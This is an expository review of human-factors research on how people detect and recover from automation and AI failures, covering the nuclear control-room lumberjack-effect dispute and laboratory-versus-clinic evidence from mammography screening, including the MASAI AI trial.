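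Skraaning and Jamieson kept human and organisational slips, such as mistakes caused by poor training, in a separate group outside the three classes. The human factors researcher Nancy Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects that design often causes such slips. For example, a driver who expects too much from Tesla's "Autopilot" may have been misled by the name. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in air traffic control and defence, complains that the classes overlap, since advice that is often wrong could count as either a faulty function or poor support for the user. For study design, the exact boundaries between classes matter less than including the kinds of failure that users will meet at work.

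Cooke also describes an experiment in which people responded differently to two kinds of failure. Teams of three had to take photographs from a remotely piloted aircraft, and one member was a researcher posing as an AI. When a display stopped showing location data, the two participants worked around the failure by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed AI misunderstood a request, they could only keep repeating it, and they often gave up and lost the photograph. Some assumed the mistake was theirs because they thought an AI should know the task better than they did. Studying how people cope with missing data may therefore not help much in predicting how they cope with an AI that is confidently wrong.

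Experiments cover these failures very unevenly. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and classified 93 failure events. They counted 82 (88%) as interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 as elementary failures, so some events evidently fell into both classes. Only two studies used systemic failures. Many of the studies also relied on very similar situations in which the driver has to take over from the car.

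Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may keep to the usual failures because they have to guess how new technology will fail, lack the resources to build more representative failures, are asking questions that don't call for variety, or find the usual failures convenient. Not needing variety is a good reason. For example, a study of whether a sound or a vibration gets drivers' hands back on the wheel faster doesn't need a broken sensor. But a study meant to show that drivers can supervise an automated car needs to include such failures, because systemic failures have brought down aircraft with professional crews.

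### Failures that people can learn to expect

Loft's main objection is to the timing of failures. Experimenters, Loft included, typically give every participant a fixed number of failures at random points in the session, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence workplaces Loft has observed, reliability depends on circumstances, and experienced people learn to predict when they will have to step in.

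Suppose the alarm adviser is wrong on 10 of 40 alarms. If the errors fall at random, an operator who wants to catch them all has to check all 40 suggestions. Now suppose all 10 errors occur among the 20 alarms that sound while the plant is starting up, when readings change quickly, and none among the 20 at steady power. The adviser is still right 75% of the time, but an operator who has learned the pattern can catch every error by checking only the 20 startup suggestions. A study with random errors would underestimate how well that operator works with the adviser, and might lead evaluators to reject a system that experienced crews could use safely.

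The pattern of failures can also mislead operators. An operator who has stopped checking the system at steady power is poorly prepared to catch the first error there, perhaps after the vendor has updated the model. A study with random failures would not reveal this danger, because participants could not learn when to expect errors.

Researchers can solve part of the problem by showing participants recorded errors from the real AI, together with the plant conditions in which they occurred. Participants then need enough cases to notice the pattern in the errors, and the session should end with some errors that fit the pattern and some that break it. Few people would notice the pattern after forty alarms with no feedback.

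### First failures and rare failures

People are often poor at detecting the first failure of an automated system and better at detecting later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. It makes sense, because participants learn from the first failure that the system can fail in this way and that the experimenters are willing to make it fail, so they start watching for another.

Averaging over many failures can therefore hide the result that matters most. Suppose operators with the adviser's old display catch 40% of first failures, and operators with a new display catch 70%. After that, both groups are alert and catch 85%. If everyone meets ten failures, the averages are:

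- Old display: (40 + 9 × 85) ÷ 10 = 80.5%.
- New display: (70 + 9 × 85) ÷ 10 = 83.5%.

The display's 30-point advantage on the first failure has shrunk to 3 points. If the real adviser fails once a year, nearly every failure will be a surprise, so the 30-point figure is a better estimate of how much the display would help the plant. Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that experiments on monitoring automation typically include several failures in one session. According to Loft, only a handful of studies have since tested people with a single failure.

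People also miss more failures when failures are rare, even after they have met the first one. The best evidence for this comes from radiologists. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% in the later session.

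This is probably because people want stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see. Their caution is usually sensible, since most faint signs of a rare event turn out to be nothing, but it makes them miss more real events. The radiologists may also have reported doubtful cases more readily in the research session because a false alarm there had no consequences, whereas one in the clinic brings a healthy woman back for further tests.

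In an earlier laboratory experiment, Gur and colleagues (2003) had 14 observers read chest images in which between 2% and 28% of cases showed a given abnormality, and found no significant effect of prevalence. This seems to conflict with the later finding, but they measured how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones, which need not change when readers become more reluctant to report. The lowest rate, 2%, was also several times higher than the rate of cancer in ordinary breast screening, and the readers knew they were in a study. Both results are consistent with rarity changing people's willingness to report abnormalities more than their ability to see them.

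Neither experiment involved an AI, and spotting a wrong suggestion differs from spotting a tumour. But someone who checks an adviser is also looking for a rare event among many normal cases, so rarity probably affects detection there too. Studies that plant many errors therefore probably overestimate how often people would notice errors in practice, though we can't tell by how much from the mammogram results.

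### What one failure per person costs

The realistic alternative is to let each participant work with correct advice for some time and then meet one failure without warning. Each person then supplies a single yes-or-no result. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two groups, the number of people required for 80% power is roughly:

**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

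For detection rates of 70% and 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.09, or about 39 people per group. A slightly more accurate version gives 42 per group, or 84 in all. Detecting a difference between 70% and 55% takes about 163 people per group. With 12 people per group, an experiment would have only about a 30% chance of detecting even the 30-point difference.

Having each person meet several failures can greatly reduce the number of participants needed, but only if this design measures the same thing as one with a single failure per person. Suppose each person meets ten failures, and results from the same person have an intracluster correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, and 16 people per group supply as much information as 42 people with one failure each. The display example doesn't meet the condition, because only the first of each person's ten failures comes as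 a surprise.

A sensible compromise is to make detection of the first failure the main outcome, then continue the session with further failures as a secondary measure. This takes a little more time per person and shows how quickly people become vigilant again. Researchers can also randomly assign different first failures to different people, so that the result does not depend on a single fault. The system should make as many correct suggestions before the first failure as the session allows, because participants will not yet be in the habit of agreeing with it if the failure comes on the third alarm.

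Professionals are hard to surprise. Crews already expect trouble in a simulator, and those tested later may have heard from colleagues what happens. Researchers could copy the mammogram study and place the failure inside something routine, such as a scheduled training session on another subject, if the crews and the plant have consented to occasional unannounced tests. Collecting 84 results this way would take many months, and few plants have anywhere near 84 crews. Utilities that use the same adviser could pool their sessions if they agree beforehand on the failures and on what counts as catching one.

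## A disputed case: automation in nuclear control rooms

The best-known prediction about what happens when automation fails rests mostly on experiments with students. When Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested it on licensed reactor operators, they did not find the predicted harm. Their critics replied that the test was too small, measured the wrong things and used the wrong kind of failure.

### The lumberjack prediction

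The "lumberjack effect" is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, people should perform better and have less workload while the automation works, but when it fails they should do worse than people with less automation, because they have lost situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. The more the aid does, the faster and more accurate the surgeon should be when it works, and the worse the surgeon should cope if it fails.

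Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no relation.

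| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The routine benefit is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is weaker. The p-values for the costs come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for situation awareness. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a designer can't tell whether operators with more automation took two seconds or two minutes longer to recover. Because the ranking depended on statistical significance, an experiment too small to detect a harm was counted as showing no harm.

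In the meta-analysis, the drawbacks of automation seemed most likely once it went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. The alarm adviser would take this step if it recommended a procedure instead of only naming a fault.

Designers still cite the result without these reservations. In a conference paper on industrial systems, Johnson (2025) describes "clear trade-offs" between routine performance and recovery from failure. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. In those four studies, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured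 performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect.

### The test with licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning published their own test in the journal *Human Factors*, online in 2019 and in print in 2020. The data came from an experiment run in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator laboratory in Norway, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). Nobody had planned that experiment as a test of the lumberjack prediction.

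Wickens and Endsley both report eight crews, and Endsley adds that each had three members, which makes 24 operators. The questionnaire statistics imply 22 respondents, so two operators are apparently missing from those results.

The crews used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators follow a written procedure and can send some commands itself. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In every condition, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve.

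A second problem followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or a failed cooling pump, and the relief system operated again. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble a third time. The researchers wrote four versions of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances, and randomly assigned them to the four conditions.

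| Measure | Effect of more automation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Not significant | – |
| Task performance | Not significant | – |
| Workload | Not significant | – |
| Situation awareness | Better | 11% |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | 41% |
| Rated difficulty staying "in the loop" | Worse | 20% |

The percentages exclude lasting differences between operators. Jamieson and Skraaning quote 30% for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions (p = 0.01). The overall comparison is the fair one to set beside the two ratings. It works out at 11% and was of borderline statistical significance (p about 0.05).

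Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They returned to the debate in 2024, after Endsley and Loft had joined it.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues object that a valve failed, whereas the prediction is about a procedure system that suddenly stops working, suggests a wrong step or conceals a critical state of the plant. If the fault is in the plant rather than the aid, a more capable aid might well help the crew deal with it.

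Jamieson and Skraaning reply that systemic failures also count as automation failures, since faulty equipment can disable automation even when its software works as designed. Endsley otherwise sides with Wickens but accepts that the stuck valve is representative of many real automation failures.

Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different failures. The stuck valve is a realistic test of what crews do when automation cannot continue. But an aid that halts at a particular step may at least show the crew where to look, whereas one that reports an open valve as closed misleads them. The experiment provides little evidence about the second kind of failure, which is more worrying for an AI that diagnoses faults.

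### Two measures of situation awareness

The improvement in situation awareness is Jamieson and Skraaning's most striking result, because they had predicted a decline. It depends on an unusual measure, the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, on a scale from 1 to 6. Plant experts had judged the parameters' importance beforehand, and the researchers scored whether each operator agreed with the experts.

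The more common measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers pause the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask participants about the situation at that moment, for example whether a valve is open, what that means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

An operator who believes that the stuck relief valve is closed, but knows that its position matters, gets full credit for that parameter on the IPAQ and fails the SAGAT question. Wickens and colleagues therefore argue that the IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that IPAQ answers may reflect hindsight, because by the end of a scenario, when it is given, the crew may have worked out what they had misunderstood when it mattered. Loft also doubts that the IPAQ measured awareness as the failure unfolded, though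 he understands why researchers hesitate to interrupt a realistic simulation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that no measure of situation awareness has been adequately validated for process control, and that the valve problem recurred throughout each scenario, so operators were not trying to recall one isolated event. They also explain that the IPAQ grew out of earlier work at the Halden laboratory, which tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of their displays. Those scores had an absolute correlation of about 0.5 with a pause-and-ask measure in two studies, but scoring the eye movements by hand took too long. The IPAQ was meant to keep the focus on important parameters without the hand scoring.

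That history explains the design but doesn't validate it, because the correlation was found with the eye-tracking measure. Looking at a gauge is also a more direct sign of knowing its value than rating its importance an hour later. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a fair complaint about double standards, because the 2014 meta-analysis counted some performance errors as signs of poor situation awareness, and that measure is at least as indirect.

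They are also right that confidence intervals can overlap despite a consistent effect when the same people work in every condition. If operators' scores range from 40 to 90 but every operator gains 5 points in a second condition, the intervals for the two averages will overlap almost completely. Endsley had doubted the result because the intervals for the four conditions overlapped.

This exchange leaves out the bigger statistical worry. The analysis appears to have treated 22 operators as independent, although they worked in eight crews and members of the same crew probably gave similar answers. Correcting for this could make a borderline finding non-significant.

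### What the operators thought

The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack prediction better than any other result in the experiment. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues question the point of collecting such ratings and then setting them aside.

Jamieson and Skraaning say that the model predicts performance, workload and situation awareness, but not how operators feel about them. The ratings might reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or a wish to please the experimenters. They add that experiments would be unnecessary if operators' opinions were enough.

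Loft gives the ratings more weight. Experienced operators cope with heavy demands by postponing tasks, simplifying them or changing their method, so their performance can stay steady while their spare capacity shrinks. Their unease may mean they could not have handled one more problem. This seems plausible and fits the way crews work, but the workload measure should then have shown some strain, and it did not. The ratings are good evidence that operators found the more automated versions harder to work with, but they don't establish whether those versions made the plant less safe.

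### Eight crews and one surprise

Wickens and colleagues suspect that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in handling the failure, and say that anyone who defends a null result must show that the study had enough power. Suppose the difference between a crew's response times in two conditions has a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews. If eight crews showed no average difference, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 50 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower.

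Jamieson and Skraaning concede that statistical power "may have been on the weaker side" for response time and task performance. They reject calculating power from the observed effect, for the reason Baguley gives. Instead, they added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. They estimate the power of this second analysis at 0.94.

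The larger analysis is an improvement, but the figure of 0.94 means little without knowing which effect it refers to. The high p-values also cannot replace a confidence interval in seconds. Loft recommends Bayes factors, but Jamieson and Skraaning distrust them because these depend on prior beliefs.

Endsley also notes that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so the crews would hardly have been surprised by one after their first scenario. Only eight scenarios in the whole experiment could therefore have surprised a crew, an average of two for each degree of automation.

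There is a good answer to the suspicion that later scenarios were too easy. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, and crews did not simply learn the solution. Some never discovered that they should close the block valve, and others discovered it late or failed to do it promptly the next time. But the later failures were still not surprises. The lumberjack prediction is most worrying for rare failures that nobody expects, and the experiment has almost no data on those.

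### The missing routine measure

The prediction is that automation helps people in routine work but leaves them worse off when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning state that the study did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the study could not test the whole prediction.

The objection is correct, though it matters less than the others. Comparing crews during failures is enough to test whether automation makes failures harder to handle. But without a measure of routine performance, the experiment can't show whether the higher degrees of automation helped crews in normal operation. If they didn't help, perhaps because crews ignored them, there is no reason to expect crews to perform worse when the automation stopped. Earlier publications by the same researchers add to the confusion, because in 2018 they listed a result of zero for this experiment in the column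 for routine performance.

Another experiment in their programme, run at a French simulator in 2002, did measure it. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, while the degree of automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, the test statistics imply only six participants, which is enough to reveal a large benefit but far too few to rule out a harm. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the system. The same presentation describes them as licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another.

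### Endsley and Loft on the wider evidence

Endsley's main argument draws on evidence beyond the eight crews. Accidents show that experienced professionals do lose track of what automation is doing. In one list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley classes 58% as cases of this kind. On this view, the lumberjack effect means that more automation makes trouble more likely, but not certain, so a few studies that find no trouble do not refute it.

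The accidents are strong evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. They don't show that it grows with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out the flights on which crews took over successfully and has no comparison with less automated aircraft. Calling the effect probabilistic works as a defence against a study of eight crews, but it would be much weaker against a study of eighty, because if automation makes poor recovery more likely, a large enough group of crews should recover worse on average.

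Endsley also suggests reasons why the effect might not have appeared in this task. Earlier studies found more harm in continuous control and when other tasks competed for attention, whereas these crews were following a checklist. Good displays may also have helped. Jamieson and Skraaning reject the claim that the crews had no competing tasks, since they had to watch the plant and deal with several growing problems at once. They add that the model makes universal predictions, so its defenders should either demonstrate them in realistic conditions or write the exceptions into the model.

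This is reasonable. An effect may be real even if it depends on the task, the display and the competing demands, but a designer needs to know those conditions before using it to choose a degree of automation.

Loft is more cautious than either side. He values testing professionals but warns against drawing broad conclusions from a handful of them. Since experts are scarce, he would also use observation at work, diaries and incident reports. These could show whether crews encounter the problem at all, but they would be poor measures of how much a given design adds to it.

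### When showing the automation's work helps

If operators lose track of automation, an obvious remedy is to show them what it is doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that the evidence for such transparency comes mainly from studies of non-experts. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested it with licensed crews in full-scope simulators.

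The first two experiments concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as devices that block unsafe actions, hold a temperature or pressure steady, or switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order. Making the activity of these devices visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. The benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

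One possible reason is that operators need to know different things about the two kinds of automation. An operator who sees that a device has blocked a valve knows why the valve will not open, but an operator watching software carry out a procedure also has to judge whether the procedure suits the situation. A display of each completed step may not help with that. The experiments do not test this explanation. The third experiment also differed from the others in its displays and tasks, and those differences, rather than the type of automation, may have removed the benefit.

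Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to agent-like automation. That is sensible advice for anyone designing an AI assistant, although the third experiment may have missed a smaller benefit.

The two successful experiments are also relevant to the lumberjack dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the Halden laboratory has found expected effects in other studies using very similar methods, so its methods cannot be hopelessly insensitive. This is a fair defence against the claim that realistic simulators are too noisy to show anything, but it doesn't show that the methods would have detected a lumberjack effect, which might be smaller than the benefit of a good display.

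### A study that could settle it

Defenders of the prediction have shown that, in laboratory tasks, more automation improves routine performance and probably makes failures harder to handle, but they haven't shown that this second effect occurs in trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that there is little evidence from professionals, and that in one realistic setting automation did not make failures much harder to handle. The evidence supports their paper's conclusion that realistic experiments have so far revealed no reliable pattern, which is milder than its conclusion about designers. That is not enough to tell a plant that it can automate further without making failures harder to handle.

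The question has become more pressing for the nuclear industry. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation in advanced reactors.

A decisive study would compare two versions of a procedure system, one on each side of the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis. The first would gather and interpret readings but leave every decision to the crew. The second would also choose the next step and carry it out. Licensed crews would use both, after enough practice to be familiar with each.

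Each session would begin with a long stretch of normal work, during which researchers would record speed and errors. Then, in half of the sessions, a valve would stick and the system would halt, as at Halden. In the other half, the system itself would be wrong, for example by reporting that an open valve had closed. Each crew would complete four sessions, one for each combination of failure type and version, in an order that varied between crews.

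To measure situation awareness without blanking the displays, a researcher playing a colleague elsewhere in the plant could phone the crew with a short question, such as which relief valves are open. The researcher could then compare the answer with the simulator's log. Crews could fill in the IPAQ afterwards to test whether high scorers also know the state of the plant.

Both sides should agree beforehand on the smallest delay that would matter. Suppose they choose 30 seconds, and the differences between a crew's two response times again have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. A study with about 36 crews would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a true delay of 30 seconds. If there were no true difference, it would also have about an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 30 seconds or more in either direction. Eight crews would be too few to rule out such a difference, even if the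 average response times were identical, because the 90% interval used in an equivalence test would extend 40 seconds either side of zero.

| Result with the more automated version | Conclusion for these crews |
|---|---|
| Routine work improves, and both kinds of failure take at least 30 seconds longer to handle | The lumberjack prediction holds |
| Routine work improves, and any delay after either failure is under 30 seconds | The trade-off is too small to matter |
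| Crews are slower only when the system itself is wrong | Wickens and colleagues were right that the kind of failure matters |
| Routine work does not improve | The study cannot test the trade-off |
| The interval for the delay includes both zero and 30 seconds | The dispute remains open |

The design would still be weak at testing how crews respond to surprise, because only the first failure each crew meets is unexpected. That leaves 18 crews for each version. If response times vary between crews by the same 60 seconds, a comparison of first failures could reliably detect only differences of about a minute or more. The researchers should report that comparison separately and space the sessions months apart. Thirty-six crews with four sessions each make 144 sessions, so several utilities would have to share the work.

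## Where laboratory predictions have been compared with real work

The dispute over control rooms continues partly because few utilities can supply enough crews to settle it. Researchers in some other fields have results from both the laboratory and real work, occasionally from the same professionals looking at the same cases.

### The general record in psychology

*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared laboratory and field effects on topics such as aggression, leadership style and memory, and found considerable agreement. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation between laboratory and field effects was about 0.7, but about 14% of the laboratory effects had the opposite sign in the field.

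The correlation between laboratory and field results was about 0.89 in industrial–organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but about 0.53 in social psychology, where roughly one effect in four reversed direction outside the laboratory. Large laboratory effects carried over more reliably than medium or small ones. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that social psychology did worse partly because more of its laboratory effects are small, and small effects reverse more easily.

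Some of those flips may be due to sampling error. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations in both the laboratory and the field, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The two estimates will then have opposite signs about 27% of the time.

These figures are weak grounds for assuming that a laboratory benefit in human–AI work has a one-in-seven chance of becoming a harm in the field. Uniform shrinkage does not affect a correlation, which would be 1 even if every effect were half as large in the field. The comparison also leaves out topics that researchers never studied in the field, and much of human–AI research is on such topics. Finally, an AI's effect can change with its next release.

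Human–AI researchers also cannot assume that the higher figure for workplace psychology applies to their own field. The Psychologist reports that even in workplace psychology, laboratory findings on performance evaluation carried over to real work less well than findings on other topics.

### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Breast screening allows a closer comparison because radiologists read thousands of mammograms a year, doctors later learn which women had cancer, and researchers can show the same images to the same radiologists again. The results use two measures: sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for further tests, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall.

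In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. The laboratory sets contained more cancers than usual. In the clinic, the radiologists were more accurate on average than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another (p < 0.01).

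Besides the change of room, the radiologists had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots, in the clinic but not in the laboratory, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*.

Soh and colleagues compared readings in the clinic and the laboratory while trying to keep the information the same. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Five read them once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, both times with the women's earlier mammograms for comparison. The other five read them in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the first group's new decisions agreed with their original ones at 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. Agreement was only slightly higher, at 0.77, when a separate group read the same images twice in identical conditions.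 For the readers without the earlier mammograms, it was 0.69. These figures suggest that having the earlier mammograms matters more than where the reading takes place, although the drop is small and comes from a different group of readers.

Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test sessions than in clinical practice, the opposite of what would happen if the laboratory setting made readers perform worse. How the researchers chose the cases probably explains part of this. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that he or she had caught and ten that he or she had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%, or somewhat higher for the five readers who had missed fewer than ten. Some of those misses were due to chance, so readers would have found more of the cancers on a second look in any setting. The increase was not statistically significant, but with five readers per comparison,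 an exact version of the researchers' test cannot produce a p-value below 0.06.

Even if radiologists' average performance is similar in the laboratory and the clinic, a laboratory test may not identify the best radiologists. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 American radiologists a test of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists later took another test. Across all the tests, the correlation between radiologists' sensitivity on the test and in the clinic was 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.36). It was 0.46 for tests with 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, and close to zero for tests with 30 cancers.

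Noise accounts for some of the weak correlation. A radiologist who catches 78% of cancers in the long run will typically score about 11 percentage points too high or too low on a test with 15 cancers. That error is large compared with the range of the radiologists' clinical sensitivity, which was 65% to 100%.

Average performance agreed better between the tests and the clinic than the radiologists' rankings did. For the same mammograms, sensitivity was 72% to 83% on the tests and 73% to 83% in the clinic, although other radiologists had done most of the clinical readings. Specificity was higher on the tests (62% to 69%) than in the clinic (47% to 62%). Such a reader study is therefore more useful for estimating how a group performs than for choosing which radiologist should supervise an AI.

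### Computer-aided detection

The history of computer-aided detection is better evidence than these studies on whether a machine's effect carries over from the laboratory, which none of them was designed to measure. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system for mammography in 1998. Radiologists using it read the images unaided, then switched on the software's marks and looked again.

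The early evidence was encouraging. In 2000, Warren Burhenne and colleagues reported running the software on the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of those mammograms had deserved a recall, and the software marked the cancer on 89 of them (77%).

That figure describes the software alone. A mark helps only if the radiologist believes it, and most marks are false. Suppose the software puts two false marks on a typical mammogram, and radiologists overlook one visible cancer per thousand women. For every thousand women, they would have to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to catch at most one additional cancer. Radiologists who dismiss that many marks will probably dismiss some true ones too.

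An early test in a working clinic also looked promising, but its design may have exaggerated the software's benefit. Freer and Ulissey (2001) had radiologists record their decisions on 12,860 mammograms before and after they saw the software's marks. The number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Radiologists who know they will get a second look may take less care over the first, so they might have found more than 41 cancers if they had never had the software.

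Two much larger studies of routine practice had disappointing results. Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues: sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
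| Fenton and colleagues: specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues: specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |

Fenton and colleagues compared the seven facilities before and after they adopted the software. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the fall in specificity was, and it meant about 30 more false alarms per thousand women without cancer. The later study found no such increase in false alarms and no benefit. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

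Neither study assigned the software at random, so facilities that bought it may have differed from those that didn't. Still, if the software had a worthwhile benefit, those differences would have had to hide it in two large studies that covered different years.

The software very likely did mark most of the overlooked cancers, but the laboratory prediction wrongly counted every marked cancer as detected. Progress in technology cannot explain the gap between predicted and actual results, because Warren Burhenne and Fenton studied software of the same generation. A small sample cannot explain it either, since the 95% confidence interval for the 77% runs from about 70% to 85%.

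### The MASAI trial

Newer AI has done much better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the AI's marks only after they had read the images themselves. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe.

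The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
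| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost no increase in false positives. Interval cancers were 0.88 times as common (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate, so the trial passed its non-inferiority test, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

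The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of about 11, even though screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, only about 17 interval cancers would have remained. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing. Some would have been found at the next screening, so AI found them earlier, and others might never have caused harm.

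This also affects how to read the gain in sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found divided by the number found plus interval cancers. The AI group's figure includes slow-growing cancers that nobody counted in the other group. If both groups had the same 355 cancers that standard screening would find or that would surface within two years, and the AI group missed 82 of them, its sensitivity for those cancers was about 77%, and the gain would be about 3 points instead of 7. The trial found no increase in the low-grade growths most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring, but the next round of screening would better test how much was gained.

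Most of the 44% cut in readings follows from the rule for how many radiologists read each mammogram. If two radiologists read 7% of mammograms and one reads the rest, the average is about 1.07 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 46%. Anyone could have calculated this beforehand, but it took a trial to find out whether one radiologist with the AI would miss more cancers than two without it.

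The radiologists were told to recall women whom the AI placed in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The low false-positive rate therefore depended on their willingness to overrule the AI's strongest warnings.

Detection may also have improved with practice. In the trial's first report, on about 80,000 women, screening found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, or 20% more with AI. Subtracting those from the final totals leaves 94 with AI and 59 without among the remaining women, or 59% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. They may be right, but chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two increases about one time in seven.

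The trial's main weakness as a guide to other hospitals is that only 16 radiologists read the mammograms of the more than 100,000 women who took part. It also covered only one region and one version of one product. All 16 radiologists knew which group each woman was in. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so a difference in skill between the groups' readers is unlikely to explain the result. But a hospital whose radiologists are less willing to overrule the AI might see more false alarms.

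### New technology or a better procedure?

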